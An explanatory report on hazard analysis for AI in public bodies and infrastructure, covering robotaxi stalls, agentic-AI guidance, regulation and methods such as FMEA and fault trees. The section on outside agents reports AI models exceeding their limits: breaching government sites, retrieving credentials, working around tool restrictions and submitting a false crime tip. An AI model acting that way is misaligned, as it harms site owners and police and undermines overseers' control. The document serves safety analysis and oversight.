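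Waymo's account supports the view that the cars met their specification. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller outages. It is less clear whether the remote service met its specification. Even an answer that arrives half an hour late is a failure in the engineer's sense only if someone had specified how fast the service must answer when a third of the city is without power. Waymo mentions no such requirement. If there was none, the omission was the flaw, and checking each part against its specification would have missed it.

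Waymo has since begun to give its cars more information about outages so that they send fewer requests, and it told the hearing that it now ranks problems by urgency. Fewer requests make a long queue less likely, but they don't remove the hazard of a car standing in a traffic lane until a person replies. An earthquake or a flood could still cause hundreds of cars to send requests at once, for reasons unrelated to traffic lights.

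The hearing also exposed a gap in the control structure. California's state agencies license robotaxis, but the city has to deal with them when they stop. Waymo apologised to the city's supervisors and agreed that it relied too much on firefighters and police to remove its cars. It would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would be able to respond faster. Without that information, the city can't tell whether the cars would cause less disruption in the next blackout.

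### How much has happened

The San Francisco case was an actual accident, and a public agency has counted the losses. The other infrastructure hazards described here are predictions. CISA and its partners describe no real accident in which AI interrupted a supply of power or water, and RAND Europe is still developing a way to look for one. Loss of skill, vendor concentration and model drift are plausible hazards, but neither source shows that any of them has yet caused a power cut.

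The agencies note that engineers have used machine learning and statistical models in infrastructure for many years, so the lack of disasters may mean that ordinary engineering discipline is enough to manage the risks. It may also mean that nobody is recording AI's part in failures. RAND Europe reports limited visibility of where operators use AI. If a water main bursts and the company blames an old pipe, an investigator may never ask whether the company had delayed the repair because of a model's output. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, so the lack of known disasters is weak evidence of safety.

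### Five kinds of risk from agents

An AI agent can send emails, change records or run commands itself, whereas a fraud score or a forecast has no effect until a person or another program uses it. In spring 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It divides the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

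Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In one scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its finance, email and contract systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then approve payments, which appear in the logs as the trusted agent's actions. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the agent, for instance if the agent's permissions are checked only at the start.

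Behaviour risks include agents reaching a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. It would then meet its only target without any part having failed. Structural risks arise where agents depend on each other, so that one agent treats another's invented answer as fact. Dutch debt collectors made a similar mistake without AI when they treated a colleague's tick box as proof of fraud. Accountability risks arise after something goes wrong. If a chain of agents approves a wrong payment, the logs may be too fragmented to show which step caused it.

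The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to require human approval for high-impact actions, and to value reversibility above efficiency. They also recommend STPA, the method that Enbergs and colleagues applied to the Dutch tax authority. Their advice is stricter than current practice. They observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", which are not low-risk tasks.

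Cybersecurity agencies wrote the guidance, and its scenarios reflect their field. Three of the five involve an attacker or a malicious insider, and a fourth involves a tool that is either malicious or badly configured. The guidance is also addressed to people who build, sell or operate agents, so a police force or a health agency could follow every recommendation and still encounter an agent that someone else operates.

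### Agents from outside

By June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model had gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during the company's internal training and evaluation. The Tribune's *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack by rogue AI agent* quotes OpenAI's admission that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. It did not access individual patients' records. AI agents also affected the websites of three other Australian agencies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

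The government learned of the breach almost three months later, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI accepted that it should have notified the government sooner, and offered technical help and funding for cyber defences. The government began reviewing what AI companies must report and whether existing law is adequate.

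Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases involving the company's Claude models. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was not freely open to them, and got round limits on Anthropic's own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withholds the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement for most of the cases.

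The Philadelphia police chose to publish an incident involving an AI model. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was undergoing a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model sent in a tip. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip's sender claimed to remember seeing somebody who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page had not described any suspect. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

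For the police, the hazard is a false tip that looks as if it came from a witness. The spam filter stopped this one, but if it had reached a detective with no better lead, it could have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on someone who happened to live on that street. Hoaxers have always been able to send false tips. The new cause is a sender with no grudge and no interest in the case, which reached the page because a program had picked it at random. The police can't easily shut out such senders. The form let people leave their name and contact details blank, and requiring those details would also put off frightened witnesses.

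Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip seems to have a different cause. The instructions for that test prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model stayed within its rules, but the rules were missing a safety constraint. In another test, the instructions did tell the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

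Anthropic ended the test that had produced the tip, then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As long as the cutoff lasts and works, it removes the hazard from evaluations, because a model being evaluated can't send anything to a police website. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which reduces the risk without removing the hazard. The cutoff doesn't apply outside evaluations. One of the cases arose while a researcher at the company was using a model for ordinary work, and customers also run agents on the live internet.

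In both countries, the affected body learned what had happened from the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The control structure lacked feedback. The company could stop the tests but didn't know for ten weeks that it had a reason to, and the police had the false tip in their records but couldn't tell that it came from a machine.

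The incidents also fit badly into the Homeland Security categories. The breach looked to the Australian government like an attack that used AI, but at OpenAI it was a failure of design and implementation, because nobody there had meant to attack anyone. A public body that considers only deliberate attackers will overlook an agent that reaches its systems while doing an unrelated task.

Leo Simonovich, who heads Siemens Energy's industrial security business, argues in the trade magazine POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the recent break-ins by test agents as near-misses. The comparison is fair, although he has a commercial interest in making it. The agents broke into working systems as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and such a goal gives them no reason to avoid a waterworks. None of the agents described here is known to have reached the controls of a physical plant.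 Whether one could depends largely on what the operator has connected to the internet. CISA and its partners advise plants to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access to their internal networks. If an operator applied the same rule to all its outside connections, a stray agent could reach much less.

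## How far methods disagree, and why

Dobbe's claim that there is no agreed way to find and remove the hazards of AI could mean several things. Analysts may use the same word for different things. They may define the system differently, so that one examines a model and another examines a whole benefits office. They may measure danger in different units, or nobody may have the authority to decide whether an analysis is good enough. Each problem needs a different remedy. A glossary would help with confused terms, for example, but it would not stop an office from approving its own work. RAND Europe's finding that no approach is widely adopted in infrastructure does not show which of these problems is the cause.

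### What the current rules ask for

Public bodies mostly use the methods of analysis prescribed in rules or official guides, and rarely pick one from the research literature. The rules are therefore a good place to look for agreement.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies on the president's behalf. OMB's 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets the strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, a record of its expected effects on the public. The agency must also train the operators, monitor the results, provide human oversight, and let people appeal and give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026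 to document that they met these requirements, and they must stop any use that falls short.

The European Union's AI Act divides the work between the provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it, and the public body that uses it. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, evaluate them and act on them for as long as the system is in use. Article 27 requires the public body to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but exempts systems that help to run critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as judging benefit claims.

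Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch government's fundamental rights assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. A team of officials, lawyers and technical staff discusses why the office wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, how staff will act on the output, and which rights this use may infringe. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire with around a hundred items. The answers earn points, and the total puts the system on one of four levels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework in 2023 that divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

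| Instrument | Who does the work | What comes out | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The US agency that uses the AI | Test results, an impact assessment and a signature accepting the risk | Deadline 3 April 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | The provider | A continuous process for identifying, evaluating and reducing risks | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The public body that uses the AI | A description of the use, the people affected, the likely harms and the planned response | From 2 December 2027 |
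| Dutch fundamental rights assessment | A mixed team in the public body | Written answers from a structured discussion | Available since 2021 |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The federal department | A score and an impact level | Compulsory since 2020 |
| NIST's framework | Any organisation that wants to | Whatever the organisation decides it needs | Voluntary since 2023 |

None of these prescribes a method of hazard analysis. Article 9 comes closest. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and only then turn to controls, information and training. But Article 9 doesn't specify how to find the risks. M-25-21 requires documentation of "potential impacts" on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and an agency could comply by writing these down in an afternoon or by spending three months on them with STPA. The security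 agencies' joint guidance on AI agents does recommend STPA, but it isn't binding.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that NIST deliberately chose not to prescribe a method in its framework, so every organisation has to interpret the framework before using it.

NIST has begun to write a more specific version for infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note of April 2026. The finished profile is supposed to guide operators towards particular practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. The note calls for fail-safe operation and for systems that degrade gracefully, losing performance gradually and visibly when conditions worsen. It does not name a method for finding out how systems might fail.

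In Europe, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a risk management standard to fill in the detail of Article 9. Providers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the law. The standard was originally due in April 2025 but was still a draft that November, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. It gave the late standards as a main reason.

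### One word for several things

The rules define risk differently. The AI Act defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. NIST's framework uses a similar formula but allows the consequences to be good as well as bad. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually those of the organisation doing the analysis. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment and the claimant never complains, the office has missed none of its targets and has saved money. An analyst who follows ISO 31000 literally could leave that case out, although it is plainly a harm under the AI Act.

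OMB's "risks from the use of AI" are broader still, covering the efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness or lawfulness of a decision. This definition mixes harms to people with qualities of the process that may not lead to harm, much as the survey of ethical AI risks that Delfos and colleagues criticised does.

The rules also differ in which systems they cover. Robodebt, one of the most harmful automated schemes on record, averaged Australians' annual income over 26 fortnights. M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so a US agency could run the same scheme without an impact assessment. The AI Act has a similar exclusion that would also leave out Robodebt. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including fixed rules, so a Canadian department would have to fill in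 the questionnaire.

Better definitions could resolve much of this disagreement. Sheh and Stanley list harmonising definitions among the aims of the infrastructure profile and ask operators to report sources of "confusion, contradiction, and ambiguity". That request is some evidence that the terms don't match in practice.

### Where the system ends

Agreeing on definitions won't settle where to draw a system's boundary, because the boundary determines who has to change something. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board also named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from growing complacent. If the system is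 only the car and the driver, the remedy is a more attentive driver, but if it includes the company, the remedy may be to change the driver's job, since people who only watch a machine tend to stop paying attention.

M-25-21 applies to the functions that rely on AI "rather than to the entirety of an information system". In the benefits office, that covers the fraud score but arguably not the rule that stops a payment after 14 days without an answer. The memo also requires appeals and human oversight, which go beyond the model. Still, an agency could describe the score accurately and report a low error rate without mentioning the deadline, even though someone who is wrongly flagged can lose their income by missing it.

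The EU splits the analysis of the same hazard between two documents. Under Article 9, the provider needs to consider only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Under Article 27, the office describes how it will use the system. The provider may not know about the 14-day rule, and the office may not know that the model flags many honest people. Someone has to combine what they know, but neither article makes this anyone's main task.

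The same dispute occurs in research on the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which 96 experts wrote for an international summit, surveys the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that its definition of a system includes the model, the user interface and the content filters but leaves out the user. The report defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability. In one of Dobbe's examples, a face recognition system's high accuracy can make it dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. In another, a weather model can be wrong quite often without endangering a flight, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

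The criticism is fair, though Dobbe acknowledges that the report briefly recommends system safety approaches. The February 2026 edition still deals with general-purpose AI. It puts more weight on the gap between test results and behaviour in use, and recommends several layers of safeguards, including measures that help society absorb harm. This widens the scope, but not enough to include the letters and deadlines of a particular office.

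### Seventeen assessments and no level of risk

The best evidence on measurement comes from a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of US agencies' AI risk assessments. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. By January 2024 nine agencies had produced 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, checked them against six activities drawn from federal guidance.

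GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 15 of the 17 assessments fully documented their method and all 17 identified uses of AI. Sixteen listed ways to reduce risk. But none evaluated how large any risk was, which GAO defines as combining the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. All but one left out likelihood entirely. Ten did not link their countermeasures to particular risks, and the other seven did so only partly. One mentioned multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable without saying what they were.

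The 17 agencies' assessments were very similar. Most agencies had followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that did not cover likelihood, level of risk or the link between risks and countermeasures. They also had only 90 days for the work, and officials said there was little historical data on AI failures in their sectors, so any estimate of likelihood would largely have been a guess.

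GAO's audit criteria aren't neutral either, because they require estimates of likelihood. Leveson and Dobbe doubt that probabilities are a sound basis for judging systems that depend on software. An agency that shared their view could have traced every hazard carefully and still failed the audit because it hadn't estimated likelihoods. Better templates won't remove this disagreement, which is about substance.

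Nobody can convert the other three instruments' results into GAO's units, so a minister who received all four assessments could not tell whether they described the same danger. At the benefits office described earlier, about 49 of 9,800 honest claimants wrongly lose their payments each year. In GAO's terms, the likelihood is 0.5% per honest claimant and the impact is the loss of an income. Under M-25-21, the agency would only record that the use is high-impact. Canada's questionnaire would give a percentage of the available points, which doesn't measure how many people lose money. The Dutch team would discuss whether the interference with people's rights was proportionate to the aim.

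The risk score in Canada's tool can also fall without any change in the danger. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for countermeasures, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system at 55% would drop from the third level to the second, where the rules no longer require a human to make the final decision. Departments get many of these points for consultation and documentation, which may well make a system safer, but the deduction doesn't depend on whether they do.

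DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to repair the template and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026. DHS had moved the expected completion date to 31 March 2027, saying that a review of federal infrastructure policy had put related work on hold. There is no mention of a second round in GAO's record.

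### Who decides that an analysis is good enough

In most of these schemes, the organisation that wants to use the AI also decides how dangerous it is. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the spending and performance of the Dutch government, asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 current or past systems, and said they had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of them. This is less alarming because 167 of the systems were experiments and about two thirds mainly served internal tasks, such as turning speech into text. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, which is more worrying. Some had never set any goals, which makes it hard to say what would count as going wrong.

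The organisations rated most of their systems as "minimal risk", and the Court concluded that they have an incentive to rate systems low. Under the AI Act, a high rating brings extra duties for the same people who choose the rating. The Court did not show how many ratings were wrong.

Something similar happened in the United States when the M-25-21 deadline arrived. In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses, and had withdrawn four others from service or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy reclassified two high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the required practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records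 management system. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had neither replied nor published an updated list.

Some of the new labels may be right. The two uses at the Department of Energy were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, which might not decide anything about anyone's rights. When an agency decides that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact cases is not high-impact, OMB requires it to publish a summary of its reasons, but no outside body has to agree with them. The "independent" reviewer of an impact assessment also works for the same agency and only has to have stayed out of the system's development. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own published list showed that the independent review was unfinished.

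The EU is not much stricter here, since the AI Act lets providers assess for themselves whether their systems comply for most high-risk uses in public administration. Delfos and colleagues report that the Dutch parliament made the data protection authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" without extending its legal mandate, and that it remained unclear how the various auditors and supervisors divided the work. GAO and the Court of Audit judge from outside, but they can only make recommendations.

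This seems to be the most serious disagreement. An office that has rated its own system as harmless never has to apply a hazard analysis method, so better methods will not help the people that system harms.

### Dobbe's argument

Dobbe's chapter of 2022 explains the lack of consensus differently, as a failure to learn from an older discipline. Set out in steps, its argument runs as follows:

1. Safety is an emergent property of the software, the people who use it and the institutions around them.
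2. An analyst therefore has to examine all of these together to find the hazards.
3. Most research on AI safety examines the model alone, meaning its data, its parameters and the objective that training rewards.
4. Most policy states principles, and leaves it unclear how an organisation should put them into practice.
5. System safety has methods for examining the whole, which fields such as aviation have relied on for decades.
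6. Neither researchers on AI nor policymakers have absorbed these methods.
7. So there is no consensus on how to diagnose and eliminate the hazards of AI in public organisations and infrastructure.

The first two steps follow from Leveson's definition of safety, and the Dutch and San Francisco cases support them. The fourth step fits the instruments above fairly well, since they call for assessments but leave the choice of method to whoever completes them.

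The third and sixth steps are claims about what thousands of researchers and officials do, and Dobbe gives little evidence for them beyond a reading of the literature. They also don't quite lead to the conclusion that nobody agrees, because if nearly everyone examined the model alone, there would be a consensus, even if a bad one. Dobbe's 2025 policy brief complains about a "dominant" technical approach, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Both could be true if AI researchers mostly agree with each other, safety engineers do too, and the two groups seldom meet. This is plausible, and it would also explain why a benefits office that asks both groups for advice gets incompatible answers.

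Dobbe calls it "naive" to think that the strategies of system safety transfer straightforwardly to AI, because AI is so flexible that it is hard to model what the system will do or to say who controls it. Anyone who models an organisation also sets down in the model who has power over whom, so Dobbe wants the people at risk to take part. A system safety analysis may show that an office should not use AI for a task at all.

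### What twelve professionals left out

Delfos and colleagues tested part of this argument by interviewing 12 Dutch professionals from 10 public organisations, including data scientists, managers and supervisors of other bodies' systems. They asked broad questions about "the risks" of machine learning and how to mitigate them, then compared the answers with Leveson's concepts.

The professionals talked about unclear responsibility, fear of blame and missing knowledge at least as much as about biased data. In one case, a citizen kept suffering wrong decisions until all the organisations involved met and found that the receiving body interpreted a piece of data differently from the body that had issued it. Several people distrusted checklists, and one supervisor said that with a checklist "people stop thinking". Most counted poor data or a poor model as a source of danger, but one doubted that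 things often go wrong in the technical details. Another knew of an algorithm that was in use despite very low accuracy.

Four things that a safety engineer would expect to hear did not come up, or hardly did:

- Nobody spoke of explicit safety goals and constraints.
- The interviewees knew that biased data reflects wider practices, but they wanted to correct the bias inside the model and did not include those practices in the design.
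- They wanted clear responsibilities, but did not describe a control structure.
- They did not mention that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, as pressure to save money grows and people forget why a precaution exists.

The first omission matters most for the question of consensus. Interviewees described having to trade accuracy against explainability, or privacy against the ability to test for discrimination, and said they had no norm for what was good enough. A constraint would give them one. If an office has decided that no payment may stop before someone establishes fraud, it can check whether an explanation is good enough for an official to use in establishing fraud.

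The study has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Twelve people in one country are a small sample, though the last interviews added little that was new. The researchers asked about risks in general, not about constraints or drift, so people who didn't mention these may still have known about them. The researchers also based their first list of categories on Leveson's theory, which made them likely to find her concepts in the answers and notice where these were missing. A researcher who started from data protection law would have found other gaps. The interviews show that some experienced people don't spontaneously think in system safety terms, but the study didn't test whether offices where people think this way cause less harm.

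### Old lessons or new methods

Kroll and colleagues agree with Dobbe that the knowledge exists, but put more of the blame on organisations. They compare disasters such as Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle loss and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find the same failings across industries. Organisations misjudge risks, reward the wrong behaviour, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to the operator. Kroll and colleagues see each of these failings in the AI industry.

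The case of Silicon Valley Bank shows how little a good method can achieve on its own. A stress test found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, which removed the finding. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

They also argue that well-known failures of AI have familiar causes. A US healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money goes to Black patients than to others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It predicted costs, as its developers had asked, but that requirement was flawed. According to Leveson, flawed requirements cause nearly all serious accidents involving software, and coding errors play a small part.

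Others think AI is different enough to need new methods. Kroll and colleagues attribute this view to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, among others, but mostly dismiss it without going through the arguments, which deserve more attention. An engineer can check a valve against its specification, but most of what a learned model does is defined only by examples, so there is no document to check it against. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, which makes it hard to list the conditions it will meet. Unlike a valve, an AI agent may also look for a way around a restriction, as Anthropic's models did when they could not complete a task. A test that assumes a component will behave in service as it did on the bench may therefore not be valid for such a model.

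Kroll and colleagues reply with the example of site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep complex, constantly changing software running. Its main tool is an error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the developers have to stop releasing new features until the service is stable again. Managers agree to this in advance, so engineers don't have to persuade them each time.

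This shows that organisations can control software they don't fully understand. It is a weaker precedent for safety, because the discipline aims at reliability, which Kroll and colleagues themselves insist is different from safety, and accepts some failure as normal. The discipline also works partly because an outage is obvious within seconds and costs the company money, whereas a wrongly stopped benefit may go unnoticed for years and costs the office nothing until a court intervenes.

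They also concede that nobody yet knows how well Leveson's methods will transfer to systems that learn from examples, or whether an engineer who records discrimination and loss of dignity as "losses" leaves out something important about them. They warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may assume that a system that has passed it is safe.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The old methods seem sufficient for setting a safety constraint on stopping payments, because an office needs no theory of machine learning to do that. But predicting how often a new model will be wrong, or whether an agent will stay within its limits, requires techniques that aviation never had to develop. An office needs these techniques most if an agent can stop payments itself, because the claimant's safety then depends on a prediction that nobody can yet make with confidence.

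### The case for variety

Some disagreement may be healthy. Older industries also differ, with chemical plants, aircraft makers and hospitals each analysing hazards in their own way. A waterworks can state its hazards as quantities, such as too little chlorine in the mains, and has years of readings to compare them with. A benefits office deals with legal rights and contested facts, and its model may have changed last month. Delfos and colleagues note that general guidelines are hard to write because so much depends on context, and suspect that this is why existing ones concentrate on the technology and the design phase. A single method for all sectors would probably have the same focus.

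A premature standard could also make a bad method permanent. The DHS template did this on a small scale, when one omission spread to nearly every sector. Many organisations now document their datasets and models in standard formats, but Kroll and colleagues say there is little research on whether this makes anything safer. If a law required such documents, offices would produce them and might then think their work was finished. Dobbe adds in the 2025 brief that large technology companies would benefit from uniform standards, because they could certify a general-purpose product once and sell it for every use.

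These are good reasons not to impose one technique, but weaker reasons to let every organisation define its own terms, set the boundary of its own analysis and choose who judges the result. When ten water companies each report risk in their own way, a regulator can't see that all ten depend on the same supplier. And if offices can use any method they like, those with problems to hide can pick the one that will find the fewest.

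Regulators could let each organisation choose its own technique but specify what the analysis must produce. A waterworks might use a method from the chemical industry and a benefits office might use STPA, but regulators could still require each to hand over a list of the losses it wants to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them, the constraint that rules out each state, and the name of whoever enforces that constraint. An outsider could check such a list without having done the analysis. None of the six instruments in the table calls for one.

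## Looking for failing parts and their probability

To draw up such a list, an office could start with one of three methods that engineers have used for more than sixty years: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and the fault tree. Engineers use all three to look for parts that fail or processes that depart from their designers' intentions, and many also assign probabilities to what they find. Both practices work well for pumps and brakes but less well for a fraud score, though better than some critics suggest.

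### FMEA

*Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on system safety, traces FMEA to a US military procedure of 1949. In FMEA, the analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, the causes of each failure, and its effects, first nearby and then on the whole system. In the slides' example, a crane's hoist motor stops because a bearing is defective. The brake holds the load still, but nobody can raise or lower it.

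Many industries then score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how hard the failure is to notice in time, so a 10 means almost nobody would notice it. They multiply the three scores and rank the failures by the result. Here are some invented scores for the benefits office.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
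|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | High score for an honest claim | Claimant gets a letter and may lose the payment | 8 | 7 | 6 | 336 |
| Letter system | Letter goes to an old address | Claimant can't answer and the payment stops | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Income register | Weekly wage entered as monthly | Claim gets a wrong score | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Payment software | Crash on payday | All payments arrive a day late | 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

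Putting the model first is reasonable. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter in the same textbook as *Safety*, calls FMEA a natural fit for machine learning because an analyst can always assume that a model will make mistakes and ask what follows. An analyst who traces a wrong score to the stopped payment has found the hazard.

But the table points to a weak remedy. If the office buys a better model and lowers the occurrence score from 7 to 5, the product falls to 240 and the lost letter moves to the top, but the office still stops payments when people don't answer. The 14-day rule has no row because it always does what the office intended, so it never fails. Claimants in hospital have no row either, because they aren't parts of the system. Analysts using FMEA also consider failures one at a time, but a payment is wrongly stopped only when there is both a wrong flag and a missed deadline.

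Multiplying the scores can also mislead, because a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example of three events with likelihoods of 20%, 10% and 3%. If the analyst ranks their severity as 1, 2 and 4, the products are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.12, and the rarest event looks least urgent. If the actual damage is 0, 1 and 7, the products are 0, 0.10 and 0.21, and the rarest event should come first.

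### HAZOP

The British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP for its plants in the early 1960s. A team applies a fixed set of guide words to each thing the process is supposed to do. For a pipe, "no" suggests a blockage and "reverse" suggests backflow. The team then asks how each problem could happen, who would notice, and what harm it would do.

One intended function of the benefits office is to send a letter and allow 14 days for an answer. Some of the guide words produce useful questions:

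- **No:** Could the countdown start although no letter went out?
- **More:** Could the letter demand papers that the law doesn't require?
- **Late:** Could the letter arrive on the twelfth day?
- **As well as:** Could debt collectors also see the flag and take it for proof of fraud?

Dutch officials demanded too many documents from parents, and Dutch debt collectors misread a tick box. A team that had asked these questions in time might have caught both mistakes, though it is easy to choose good questions in hindsight.

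Researchers have proposed extra guide words for machine learning, including "incomplete" and "perturbed". *Planning for Mistakes* suggests applying guide words to the training data and monitoring as well as the model. The word "incomplete" might lead a team to notice that inspectors had mostly visited the south of the town.

HAZOP covers more of the office than FMEA does, because it can start from a letter or a deadline as well as from a machine. However, it relies heavily on the participants' judgement, and it looks for departures from an intention, so no guide word will reveal that the intention itself is dangerous. MIT OpenCourseWare warns that HAZOP may leave out hazards that come from "stable factors", and the 14-day rule is such a factor.

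### The fault tree

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Bell Labs devised it in 1961 to analyse the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted event at the top and asks what could bring it about. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. This tree uses the benefits office's figures and splits the missed deadlines into two invented causes:

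- The office stops an honest claimant's payment (**AND**)
  - The software flags the claim: 5%
  - No answer arrives within 14 days (**OR**)
    - The letter goes astray: 4%
    - The claimant is too ill to answer: 6.25%

If two events are independent, the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. The probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus that product. The OR gate therefore gives 4% + 6.25% − 0.25% = 10%. The AND gate gives 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or 49 of the 9,800 honest claimants. For rare events, engineers often skip the subtraction, which here would give 10.25% instead of 10%.

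A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: a flag combined with a stray letter, and a flag combined with an illness. A safeguard helps by adding another thing that must go wrong. If the office phones everyone who hasn't answered, and 20% of the calls fail to get through, the probability of the top event falls to 0.1%, or about 10 people a year.

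That figure assumes that the events in the tree are independent. If the office rings people at home, it won't reach those in hospital. If all the ill claimants miss the call, and so do 20% of the others, the office wrongly stops about 34 payments, more than three times the tree's figure. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this a common cause failure, and give the example of a flood that disables several systems at once. A second model bought to check the first can have the same problem because, according to *Planning for Mistakes*, models that learn from the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

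An analyst could add the 14-day rule to the tree as a third condition under the AND gate, with a probability of 100%. The tree would then show that the top event cannot happen without the rule. But someone looking for faults has little reason to write down a rule that works. MIT OpenCourseWare points out a similar gap in a 1983 fault tree for TCAS, a system that warns of mid-air collisions. The tree had no branch for the controller failing to notice an alert on the screen.

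### Reliable and unsafe

These gaps arise because FMEA and the fault tree are mainly tools for making systems reliable, and a more reliable part can make a system less safe. *Safety* borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve would make even a thin-walled tank safer.

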